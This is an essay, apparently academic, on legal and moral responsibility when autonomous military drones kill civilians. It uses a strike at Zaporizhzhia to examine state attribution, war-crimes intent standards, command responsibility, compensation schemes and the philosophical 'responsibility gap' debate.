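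Gaeta thinks the search for a causal link is a mistake. Roberto Ago, whose reports were the basis for the Commission's rules, insisted that attribution has nothing to do with natural causation. An act belongs to a state because a legal rule assigns it to the state. If soldiers carry out an attack as part of their work for the state, the attack is the state's, whether their aim or the weapon's software determined where it landed. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if deciding to deploy an automatic gun is enough of a link, deciding to deploy a more independent machine should be enough too.

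Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches much the same result by looking at the commander. A commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets breaks the law by using it, and because the commander is an organ of the state, the state breaks the law too. The drawback, in her view, is that the state's responsibility then depends on finding fault with a commander, who may have acted reasonably in using a complicated weapon that had passed its tests. She therefore proposes, while making clear that this is not current law, that states might be held directly responsible for any fully autonomous weapons they field in future, as if the weapons were their agents.

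Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), objects that such proposals have no basis in the articles, which the Commission wrote with only human beings in mind. Article 7 covers a commander who exceeds his orders, but not a machine that exceeds its commander's. (He also reports that Boutin lets the state off in the case of the uncontrollable machine, whereas she concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states at all.)

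Gupta is right about the text, but his objection does not defeat Gaeta's argument, because she treats the soldiers as the organs of the state and the machine as their weapon. His objection would matter more if a weapon began an attack nobody had launched, such as an armed surveillance drone that started firing by itself, though even then somebody would have decided to arm it. If Russian soldiers launched the drone at the petrol station at Zaporizhzhia, the attack was Russia's act, including the part that the software carried out.

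### Attacks that may break no rule

An attack that kills civilians can be attributable to a state without being unlawful. Pacholska imagines an army base with an automatic gun that recognises armed people who ignore warnings. One night, civilians carrying machetes for protection flee a nearby village and keep walking towards the base despite its lights and sirens. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look, they report that the group seems hostile, and he authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires without anyone checking.

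Pacholska argues that if the sentries checked, the army may have broken no rule, because the commander did everything he could and made an honest and reasonable mistake. She accepts that lawyers disagree about this, but cites the commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia. In 2005 it would not treat damage from shelling as unlawful without evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct. If the gun fired without a check, she thinks the army broke both its duty to take precautions and the ban on attacking civilians.

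Gaeta disagrees about mistakes, arguing that an attack on civilians breaks many of these rules even if the error was reasonable. The dispute could decide who receives compensation. On Gaeta's view, the villagers' families have a claim in both versions of the story, but on Pacholska's they have one only if the army failed to check.

Russia would find it awkward to plead an honest mistake at Zaporizhzhia, because it would have to admit launching the drone, explain what it was aiming at and show how its soldiers had checked the target. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and an army may attack one only if the station makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Russia could argue this if army vehicles refuelled there, but no published evidence shows that they did. Even if they did, Russian commanders had a duty to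 choose a weapon and a time of day that would limit the danger to people in the flats beside the station.

Russia could instead argue that the drone malfunctioned. Under Article 23 of the Commission's text, a state is excused if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to obey the rule. It loses this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk. An engine failure never seen in a thousand earlier flights might qualify, but a navigation error that engineers expect in one flight out of ten would not, because the army accepted that risk when it launched the drone.

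A legally responsible state owes reparation, including compensation for financial losses and, where money cannot repair the injury, an acknowledgement or an apology. But Ukraine would struggle to find a court that could order this. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction over that dispute, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The register that the Council of Europe set up in 2023 records claims for damage in Ukraine but does not pay them.

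### Why a claimant needs to know the sender

None of the rules of attribution helps a claimant who cannot name a state. Under Article 4, the claimant has to show whose soldiers launched the weapon. Under Article 8, the claimant has to identify both the people who launched it and the government that instructed or controlled them. Article 11 applies only when a state has identified itself by adopting the attack. Estonia has nobody to sue over the drone that hit its power plant at Auvere, because prosecutors could not establish where it came from.

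In the Corfu Channel case, however, Albania had to pay even though the court never found out who had laid the mines. Two British warships struck them in Albanian waters in 1946, and dozens of sailors died. The ICJ decided in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Gupta suggests applying a similar duty to AI, so that a state would have to prevent autonomous systems from causing harm from its territory.

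A claimant using this route would need to identify the state that controlled the place, rather than the sender. That state could still reply that it had done its best or could not have known. Estonia would gain little from this route in the Auvere case. The drone came out of Russian airspace, but if it was a stray from the Ukrainian raid on Ust-Luga, Russia was presumably trying to stop it.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

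A prosecutor needs a named person, an act and a state of mind. Some scholars have argued that a machine can perform the act. Gabriel Hallevy argues that any physical movement counts as an act, willed or not, so a robot that moves its arm has acted. On the traditional view, an act is a bodily movement that a person wills, so a machine cannot perform one.

Gaeta shows that a court doesn't need a theory of machine action to try someone for an unlawful attack. The war crimes of unlawful attack consist of directing or launching an attack, and the person who uses the weapon does that. If the weapon then fails and hits civilians, the failure may be relevant to what the user intended, but the user has still carried out an attack.

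Courts have treated cars similarly. In 2019 a Tesla steering itself ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver and sentenced him to probation. He had a duty to watch the road, but a crew whose drone has no communications link cannot watch anything after launch, so they have to do their checking beforehand.

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes in Article 8. Prosecutors could consider three of them after a drone strike:

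- intentionally directing attacks against civilians
- intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects
- launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage

To prove an attack on civilians, the prosecutor only has to show that the accused directed an attack and that civilians were its object, not that anyone died.

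Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A man who bombs a room to kill a soldier, knowing that the soldier's children are also there, intends the children's deaths in this sense, even if he regrets them. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that the children are there, he does not intend their deaths, because he is not aware that they *will* die.

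Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, by contrast, an attack on civilians is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this wording to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces shelling and sniping at Sarajevo. Gaeta reads the judgment as requiring intent to make the attack but only recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians. Other courts, including Bosnia's, have followed the judgment. But the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which guides its judges, requires intent on both points.

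### Why it matters whether recklessness is enough

People who launch autonomous weapons usually know only that there is a risk of harm. A commander might believe, for example, that his drone has a one in twenty chance of attacking civilians. If recklessness is enough for a conviction, a prosecutor can argue that he took a serious and unjustified risk. If he has to be aware that the drone will attack civilians, he is not guilty of that crime, and he would be nearly as safe from conviction if the chance were one in five.

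If a commander sends a hundred drones, each with a 5 per cent chance of attacking civilians, and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. He knows that some civilians will come under attack, though he can still say of each launch that it would probably go well. Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not settle whether a court should consider one launch or all hundred. A prosecutor may do better to charge the whole campaign. In 2024 the ICC issued warrants for a former Russian defence minister and three senior commanders over a series of strikes on Ukraine's electricity system.

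Marta Bo, whom Gaeta cites, thinks the ICC can punish most indiscriminate attacks if "intentionally" covers the most serious forms of risk-taking. Otherwise, most fall outside the court's reach, except those that cause excessive harm. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, challenges the claim that tribunals have established recklessness as a general standard for war crimes. He also questions how far judgments like the one against Galić can create customary law.

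Lowering the standard to include recklessness calls for caution, because almost any attack in a town puts civilians at some risk, and soldiers might face prosecution whenever something went wrong. But recklessness covers only unjustified risks, so a court could still acquit a commander who had taken sensible precautions against an important target. The case for including recklessness seems stronger for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because an army can measure and record an autonomous weapon's error rate before anyone uses it.

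Ukrainian courts, as well as the ICC, could try these cases. Under Ukrainian criminal law, people act intentionally if they foresee harm and consciously accept it, even if they don't want it. This standard is close to recklessness, and it could matter in the case Ukrainian investigators opened on the day of the Zaporizhzhia strike.

In some cases a court can also apply the ordinary law of murder. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, although it thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Regular soldiers are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but the three men did not have this immunity, partly because Russia denied that they belonged to its forces. A Russian soldier on trial for the strike at Zaporizhzhia could claim it, so a Ukrainian prosecutor would have to prove a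 violation of the laws of war.

### Commanders who should have known

A commander can be guilty without ordering an attack. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. This wording seems to cover a commander who ignored his engineers' reports.

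Command responsibility is of limited help to a prosecutor because it requires that someone under the commander committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. If the crew launched the drone in good faith and its software attacked a bus, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

Malik and colleagues, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, describe how an autonomous weapon may act so quickly that its commander receives no information that would put him on notice before it does harm. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges required such information in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, and refused to read "should have known" into their own rules. The ICC is not bound by that decision, since its treaty expressly includes "should have known".

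Malik and colleagues also quote the judges as saying that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. But the judges were discussing people who *order* crimes, and they went on to require awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. This standard could help prosecutors more than the quotation suggests, because a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has usually ordered the attack, and records of the weapon's earlier mistakes may show what he thought was likely.

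### The crew, the commander and the developer at Zaporizhzhia

Whether the people behind the Zaporizhzhia strike are guilty depends first on what they knew about the petrol station. If they knew it had no military use, they intentionally directed an attack against a civilian object. Under the Rome Statute this would be a war crime even if the drone had landed in an empty field. It would not matter which tank the software picked or why the drone missed.

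If the Russians involved believed that the station supplied the army, the drone's error rate matters. The three deaths would then have resulted from an attack on what they took to be a military target. No published evidence shows what any of them knew, so one can only consider the possibilities.

Suppose the crew, the commander and the developer all knew that one drone in ten missed and hit something nearby. The ICC would probably not find the crew and the commander guilty of attacking civilians, because they neither meant to hit the flats nor knew that the drone would. The crime of causing excessive harm also requires them to know that the attack *will* cause it. The corresponding rule for states in Additional Protocol I is broader, since it bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause such harm. Russia could therefore be responsible for an attack even if nobody was guilty of a crime.

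A court that accepted recklessness as grounds for conviction would be more likely to convict the commander than the crew if he could have chosen another weapon or a time when fewer people were nearby. A developer who had reported the error rate honestly would be less likely to be convicted than either. An ICC prosecutor who charged the developer with assisting a crime would have to show that he supplied the software for the purpose of facilitating that crime.

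*They ignored warnings.* Suppose that four of the last ten drones had hit housing and that someone had reported this. Gaeta argues that a person who attacks with a weapon that has already gone astray may have acted with intent. One earlier accident would hardly show intent, but a long run of them might. If a commander keeps sending drones that regularly hit flats, judges may infer that he expects or wants them to. If the crew had also seen the reports, they might be guilty too, and they could not defend themselves by pointing to a plainly unlawful order. If they were guilty, Article 28 could apply to a senior officer who did nothing.

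A developer who hid the warnings from the army might deserve more blame than the crew, but there is no obvious crime to charge him with under international criminal law. Gaeta explains that programmers usually work in peacetime, whereas a war crime needs a connection with a particular armed conflict. That connection would be easier to prove if he wrote attack software for Molniyas after the invasion of Ukraine had begun, but it would be harder to prove that he intended attacks on civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta mentions the possibility that courts might extend this duty to the individuals who do the checking, but acknowledges that the idea still needs to be worked out.

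*They had no means of knowing.* In the last case, the crew received a sealed drone and a destination, and the commander received false test results that he had no way of knowing were false. Neither the crew nor the commander would be guilty for what happened to the people in the street, because they were unaware of the danger. The developer might not know the error rate either, if he had trained the software only on simulated petrol stations. But he would know that he had never tested it in a real street, and a court that punished recklessness could count that against him.

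Russia's responsibility would hardly change. Its soldiers would still have carried out the attack, and an army that uses a weapon in a city without finding out how often it misses has not taken all feasible precautions.

### Attacks that nobody observes

In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt defended existing law. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, Schmitt holds that the operators who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what follows, including the weapon's assessments of what precautions to take. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this argument fails when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a communications link, because nobody can verify what its sensors detected, even afterwards. He also writes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody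 is watching is unlikely to face prosecution.

Part of the disagreement is over what "responsible" means. Schmitt is right that commanders have duties before they launch, even when they use a weapon they cannot watch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that an unobserved attack can still break humanitarian law, and his prediction about prosecutions is plausible. But a commander who could not have foreseen a death would usually be innocent even with a working camera feed, unless the feed let him see the victim in time to stop the attack.

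Castellanos-Jankiewicz seems to ask for too much when he ties intent to the attack as the drone carries it out. A commander can intend to attack a petrol station without knowing what the drone's sensors will detect when it arrives. Prosecutors may find evidence of that intent in the commander's orders and the mission file, even if nobody watched the strike.

His argument is stronger if a drone searching a large area for army lorries kills a bus driver. The mission file would show a lawful purpose, and there might be no picture of the attack. A prosecutor could perhaps prove that the commander had accepted a risk, but that may not be enough for the ICC.

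### Making states pay without proof of a crime

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, considered cases like the bus driver's, in which an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately, but no person intended it or was reckless. In 2016 she proposed treating such cases as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation instead of going to prison. Malik and colleagues describe her proposal as a way to address the accountability gap by holding states responsible instead of individuals. The victim's family would not have to prove which soldier or engineer was guilty. In a 2022 article Crootof extended the idea to other weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

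States already owe reparation for breaches of international law even when no crime is proved, so the extended proposal would matter most where there may have been no breach. If the sentries had checked the villagers who were carrying machetes, the army would owe their families nothing on Pacholska's view, but a rule that covered lawful harm would require it to pay. At present, states that kill civilians by mistake sometimes make voluntary payments without admitting that they broke the law.

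Space law offers a precedent. A 1972 treaty requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. But satellites rarely do such damage, and Canada knew whose satellite it was. In a long war, armies would face many claims, and a government that denies launching a drone is unlikely to pay for the damage.

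Armies could also treat compensation as the price of causing deaths. If further tests would cost two million euros and prevent ten deaths, and the army had to pay 100,000 euros for each death, it would save a million euros by skipping the tests. Testing would save the army money only if the payment were more than 200,000 euros per death. Families may also want more than money, and Crootof's scheme would still allow the prosecution of anyone who had committed a crime.

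### Kherson, where people choose the victims

Courts also struggle to hold anyone to account when a person controlled the drone throughout. On 4 August 2026 a Russian drone pursued Yuriy, a 52-year-old trader, through a market in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. He held up a handful of garlic to its camera to show that he sold vegetables. The operator could see him on live video but still detonated the explosive. Yuriy survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds. Slugger O'Toole (2026), a Northern Irish political blog, uses his case to argue that while lawyers have worried for years about machines that leave nobody to prosecute, human pilots have been hunting civilians in Kherson.

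In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks along that part of the Dnipro river had killed nearly 150 civilians in ten months and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Much of its evidence came from more than 300 videos and over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram. The perpetrators had published many of these themselves, which gives a prosecutor very strong evidence of intent.

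Very few suspects have appeared in court. In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named ten soldiers from one Russian regiment as suspects, but had to serve the notices in their absence. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in Ukraine but little prospect of getting the suspects arrested. The special tribunal that Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create in 2025 will try senior leaders for the invasion, so it will not hear cases against drone pilots for killing civilians.

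Slugger O'Toole concludes that the responsibility gap has become an enforcement gap. This is a fair description of Kherson, but the two gaps need different remedies. Ukraine has tried captured Russian soldiers in person since 2022, and the ten suspects may yet travel abroad or be captured, when the videos will still be useful. Arresting a commander for recklessness achieves nothing if recklessness is not a crime. For now, arrests would probably lead to far more convictions than a new rule on recklessness, because most of the suspects in Kherson apparently acted on purpose.

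Autonomous drones could also deprive prosecutors of the kind of evidence they have in Kherson, where videos exist because the drones sent pictures to their pilots. The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing. If crews used drones like those in Kherson, there might be no recording of a man holding up garlic, and a prosecutor would have to work out from fragments and a list of object classes whether anyone had meant to kill him.

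## Judging moral responsibility when no one meant the harm

A court may find nobody guilty after a drone kills bystanders, and their families may still feel that somebody is to blame. They could be right, since many blameworthy acts are not crimes. But some philosophers argue that there will be a "responsibility gap" once weapons become autonomous enough: nobody will deserve blame for some of the deaths they cause, even though a soldier who caused the same deaths would deserve blame. Others think that the gap does not exist, or that we can tolerate it.

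### How the argument works

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

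Machines that learn make it harder to hold a manufacturer responsible for harm. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so even a better engineer could not have prevented them all. The manufacturer may know how often such lifts go wrong, but Matthias thinks knowing this doesn't give anyone control over a particular mistake.

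Matthias accepts that blameless accidents also happen with ordinary machines. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. In his view, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines would make such cases common, and that people would not be willing to give the machines up.

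Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this reasoning to war, using his example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers for its own reasons. His argument has five premises:

- People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
- The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon do not control whom it attacks.
- The commander who sends the weapon does not control this either.
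- The weapon cannot bear responsibility itself.
- In a just war, someone must be able to bear responsibility for the deaths.

If all five are true, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things nobody programmed it to do. Sparrow compares blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

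The commander seems a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire has to answer for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he finds it an odd defence of "smart" weapons, since it treats them as guns with poor aim. If a weapon really chooses its targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but do not determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander. Sparrow does not say where that point lies, and he admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack someone else remains "somewhat mysterious".

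Sparrow thinks it makes sense to blame a machine only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or take it apart, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot on learning that it was innocent. A robot that met this condition would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

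He expects robots to remain like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to deserve blame.

The drone at Zaporizhzhia does not fit this description. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and this drone apparently only matched images to classes that people had listed. Matthias's argument fits it a little better, because nobody can tell by reading a trained network what it will mistake for a propane tank. But engineers can test a fixed network before they use it, and there is no evidence that this one kept learning after launch. Sparrow's argument therefore gives little support to the claim that nobody is to blame for the three deaths because a machine picked the target.

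### Why someone should have to answer for a death

Sparrow's last premise is about respect. He thinks the least we owe the people we kill in war is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that armies would fight much worse wars if nobody could identify the people who committed war crimes.

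Sparrow objects to weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to find a culprit, though he does not demand one for every accident. He thinks the lack of a culprit is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides who will step on them.

The premise combines a demand for blame with a demand for an explanation. Relatives could learn who launched a weapon, for what purpose and how it failed, even if everyone involved had behaved well. An army that refused to tell them would be treating the dead with contempt. It is less obvious that an army shows contempt when it gives a full and honest account showing that nobody was at fault.

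### Commanders who knowingly take a risk

In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenged the claim that commanders lack control. A commander who orders a weapon to search a district does not control whether it bombs a particular lorry, but does control whether it might bomb anything there, because without the order it would not be there. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which captive dies.

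Commanders usually have better intentions than this killer, so Himmelreich also describes a mountain rescue leader who sends a team out in dangerous conditions. The injured climber and one of the rescuers die. The leader may have made the right decision, but still has to justify it and perhaps apologise. The example supports a duty to answer for risks, but Himmelreich leaves open when a commander also deserves blame. Wood and Rebera suggest that people who use a system whose inner workings nobody can see may deserve blame for negligence if they can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous.

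Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, attack the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people they killed. Simpson and Müller argue that giving dangerous tools to someone who is not competent to use them is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone. They would say the same of an army that sends out a robot with some judgement but not enough.

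Sparrow has a good answer to this. Kony armed children who he knew were unfit to fight, and he wanted the killings. Suppose instead that an army has tested a robot for years and found it more reliable than its soldiers. Sending it is not negligent, so if it massacres prisoners for reasons of its own, negligence cannot explain why the commander is to blame. Sparrow could also reply to Himmelreich that we do not blame parents for having children, though they know some children grow up to commit crimes.

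But grown children are free to leave home, whereas a commander chooses to put an armed machine among people. That choice makes the commander answerable for sending the robot, but it doesn't make him or her a murderer of prisoners, and the prisoners' families might feel that this was not enough. The dispute hardly matters for weapons like the one at Zaporizhzhia, because Sparrow and his critics agree that those who send them answer for the risk.

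### Sharing responsibility among many people

Marcus Schulzke objected in 2013 that looking for a single culprit does not suit armies, which already divide responsibility. Soldiers fire, officers decide where and under what rules, and politicians decide whether to fight. In his view, the people who develop an autonomous weapon and the people who set the limits of its use share responsibility for what it does.

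Sparrow could reply that if everyone has a good excuse, there is no responsibility to share. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, offer a precise way to examine this by counting someone as responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever the others did.

Suppose a drone hits a bus after its developer skipped a test and its commander skipped a check. Either step alone would have prevented the strike, so both people are responsible. Jiang and Naumov warn that this kind of shared responsibility often leads to a "circle of blame", in which each person points to the other.

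Suppose that saving the bus required both the test and the check. If both people skipped their part, neither could have saved the bus alone, so by this definition nobody is responsible. This gap in responsibility has nothing to do with autonomy. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a prisoner on death row who is spared only if a clemency board and a governor both agree. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither counts as responsible, because neither could have guaranteed his survival.

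Most of us would still blame them both. People can be at fault for not doing their part even if someone else's failure would have made it useless, so the definition seems too narrow for moral blame. It is more useful for showing how an organisation can arrange its work so that everybody has an excuse.

Isaac Taylor argued in 2021 that groups, such as armed forces and the arms industry, can bear responsibility when no individual does. The philosopher Philip Pettit has discussed a voting puzzle that helps show how this could happen. Three officers must decide whether a weapon's software is reliable and whether the search area is clear of civilians, and they will launch the weapon only if both are true. The first officer thinks both are true. The second trusts the software but thinks there are civilians in the area, and the third thinks the area is clear but distrusts the software. If they vote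 on each question separately, the majority answers yes to both and they launch the weapon, although two of the three think they shouldn't. If it kills someone, each officer can say that he voted honestly, but the army should have had a better procedure.

By Sparrow's test, we cannot blame a robot because it cannot suffer, so it is hard to see how we can blame an army, which has no feelings of its own either. Those who agree with Taylor can reply that an army consists of people who can feel shame, pay compensation and change the procedure. However, many of those who pay will have had nothing to do with the launch.

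### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons will cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. Their first example is a bridge, which engineers design to withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods. They call this required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". Engineers who use too much sand in the concrete are to blame if the bridge falls, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a flood expected once in 300 years knocks it down, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

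They think a tolerance level for weapons could similarly permit some mistakes, such as one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants, but only if civilians on the other side face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an army without such weapons, and only if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

They also have to show that the risk is distributed fairly, because the weapons protect the soldiers who send them while civilians remain in danger. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy removes the risk for half of them and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. Another nearly removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 11. The totals are almost the same, but under the second policy a million people face five times their original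 risk for everyone else's benefit. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons are acceptable if they resemble the first policy, where everyone becomes safer, and no equally effective policy would spread the risk more evenly.

It matters whether we count the risk to civilians per attack or in total. Suppose crewed attacks kill a civilian one time in ten and autonomous ones one time in thirty. If the army makes 10 crewed attacks a month, we expect one death. If it switches to cheap autonomous drones and makes 60 attacks a month, we expect two. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the drones as three times safer, even though civilians would be twice as likely to die. The drones would fail Simpson and Müller's test, which concerns the total risk civilians face.

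Unpredictable software may pass the test in some settings. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even "self-learning" weapons may be morally acceptable under restricted conditions. Simpson and Müller suggest that their own conditions would be easiest to meet in air combat, on the sea floor and on nearly uninhabited land.

Sparrow can answer that a low risk does not amount to respect. Nobody attacked the people on the bridge, but a weapon did attack the civilian it mistook for a soldier. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. We no longer think it dishonourable to kill with artillery, and they expect people to get used to robots, as shoppers got used to self-service tills. The comparison with tills is poor because tills are not used to kill, and people can get used to things that are wrong. Artillery is a harder case for Sparrow, because killing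 someone with a shell shows them no more respect than killing them with a drone. His objection therefore depends on whether the person who launches the drone accepts responsibility as a gunner would.

### Gaps that people might welcome

John Danaher, a legal scholar, warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody deserves it. He thought they might punish a scapegoat instead. In a later article he argued that a responsibility gap can sometimes be good. Some choices, such as a doctor's choice between two patients who need the only ventilator, are tragic because every option wrongs someone. Whoever chooses may suffer guilt and blame for years, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare them that.

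Sparrow's side can point out that the doctor has to choose, while an army can often decide not to attack. The burden may also do some good, since an officer who expects to feel guilty has a reason to look at the photograph again. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, similarly thinks that drugs and implants that suppress soldiers' fear or remorse could remove the hesitation that prevents atrocities. Danaher's argument is more persuasive for hospitals than for armies. In a war, the relief would go to the people who launched the weapon, and the victims would get nothing.

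### What the senders at Zaporizhzhia would still owe

Disputes about responsibility for unintended harm are mostly about blame, but people who cause harm may also have duties to explain what they did, repair the damage and prevent more of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell the driver that he was not to blame, but we would think something was wrong with him if he shrugged and drove on.

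Suppose that the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia took every reasonable care. They had good evidence that the petrol station supplied the army, had tested the drone in real streets, had looked at the flats next door, had picked an hour when few people would be about, and had no safer way to attack. On most views, nobody would then be to blame for the deaths of Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. (Some philosophers hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they attack military targets. If they are right, and Russia's cause is unjust, the only sufficient precaution was not to launch.)

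There would still be a duty to explain the strike. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its result, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. A complete log from the drone might show which object the software selected, but only the people who planned the attack could tell the families why they thought that petrol station was worth the danger. Russia has not acknowledged the strike, so it has failed the families on this point, however careful its soldiers were.

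The duty to repair the harm would also remain. Simpson and Müller describe a company that sells a useful malaria drug, knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. It seems at least as fair for an army to pay when it takes a risk for its own benefit and kills someone who never agreed to that risk. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States eventually paid 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

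*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating some AI systems the way maritime law treats ships whose owners can't be reached. A claimant can sue the ship itself, and if the owner does not appear, a court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship did wrong. But a cheap plywood drone that has blown itself up is worth nothing to a claimant, so the money would have to come from a state or from a fund that states had paid into beforehand.

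The senders had done what they could before the strike, but their duty to prevent harm would become more demanding after it. The strike was evidence that the drone could miss a petrol station and hit a block of flats. If they launched another one the next day without finding out why, they could no longer claim to have been careful. But the drone transmitted nothing, so its crew may not have known where it landed. An army that uses such drones therefore has to try to find out what they hit, even if only by reading the local news.

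Now suppose that the senders took no care. They never checked whether the station had any military use or what stood next to it, and they tested the drone only on simulated streets. They would be to blame for the deaths even if they did not want anyone to die. A commander who picked the place would deserve more blame than a crew who received a sealed drone and a set of coordinates. A developer who told the army that the drone was ready without testing it properly would also deserve considerable blame. Having software make the final selection would not reduce the blame any of them deserved.

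They would have the same three duties, but fulfilling them would take more. They would have to explain what they had failed to check, and money without an apology would not be enough. They would also have to stop the flights until someone had tested the drone properly. The care they took affects whether they are to blame and how much they owe, but they owe the families something either way, so any gap in responsibility here is only about blame.

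### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

When nobody obviously deserves blame, people may blame whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

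One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who were used to automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand. In both cases, Elish found, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the systems that had put them in that position. She chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often operators are blamed in this way.

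Operators can also deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the software did not account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

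Filler worries more about leaders. He describes military AI as a potential "moral car wash" that lets them see violence as something a system authorised rather than as their own act. They can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent a mistake, and so push accountability down to operators who could not have prevented it either. In his view, institutions, not AI, create the responsibility gap, either deliberately or through negligence.

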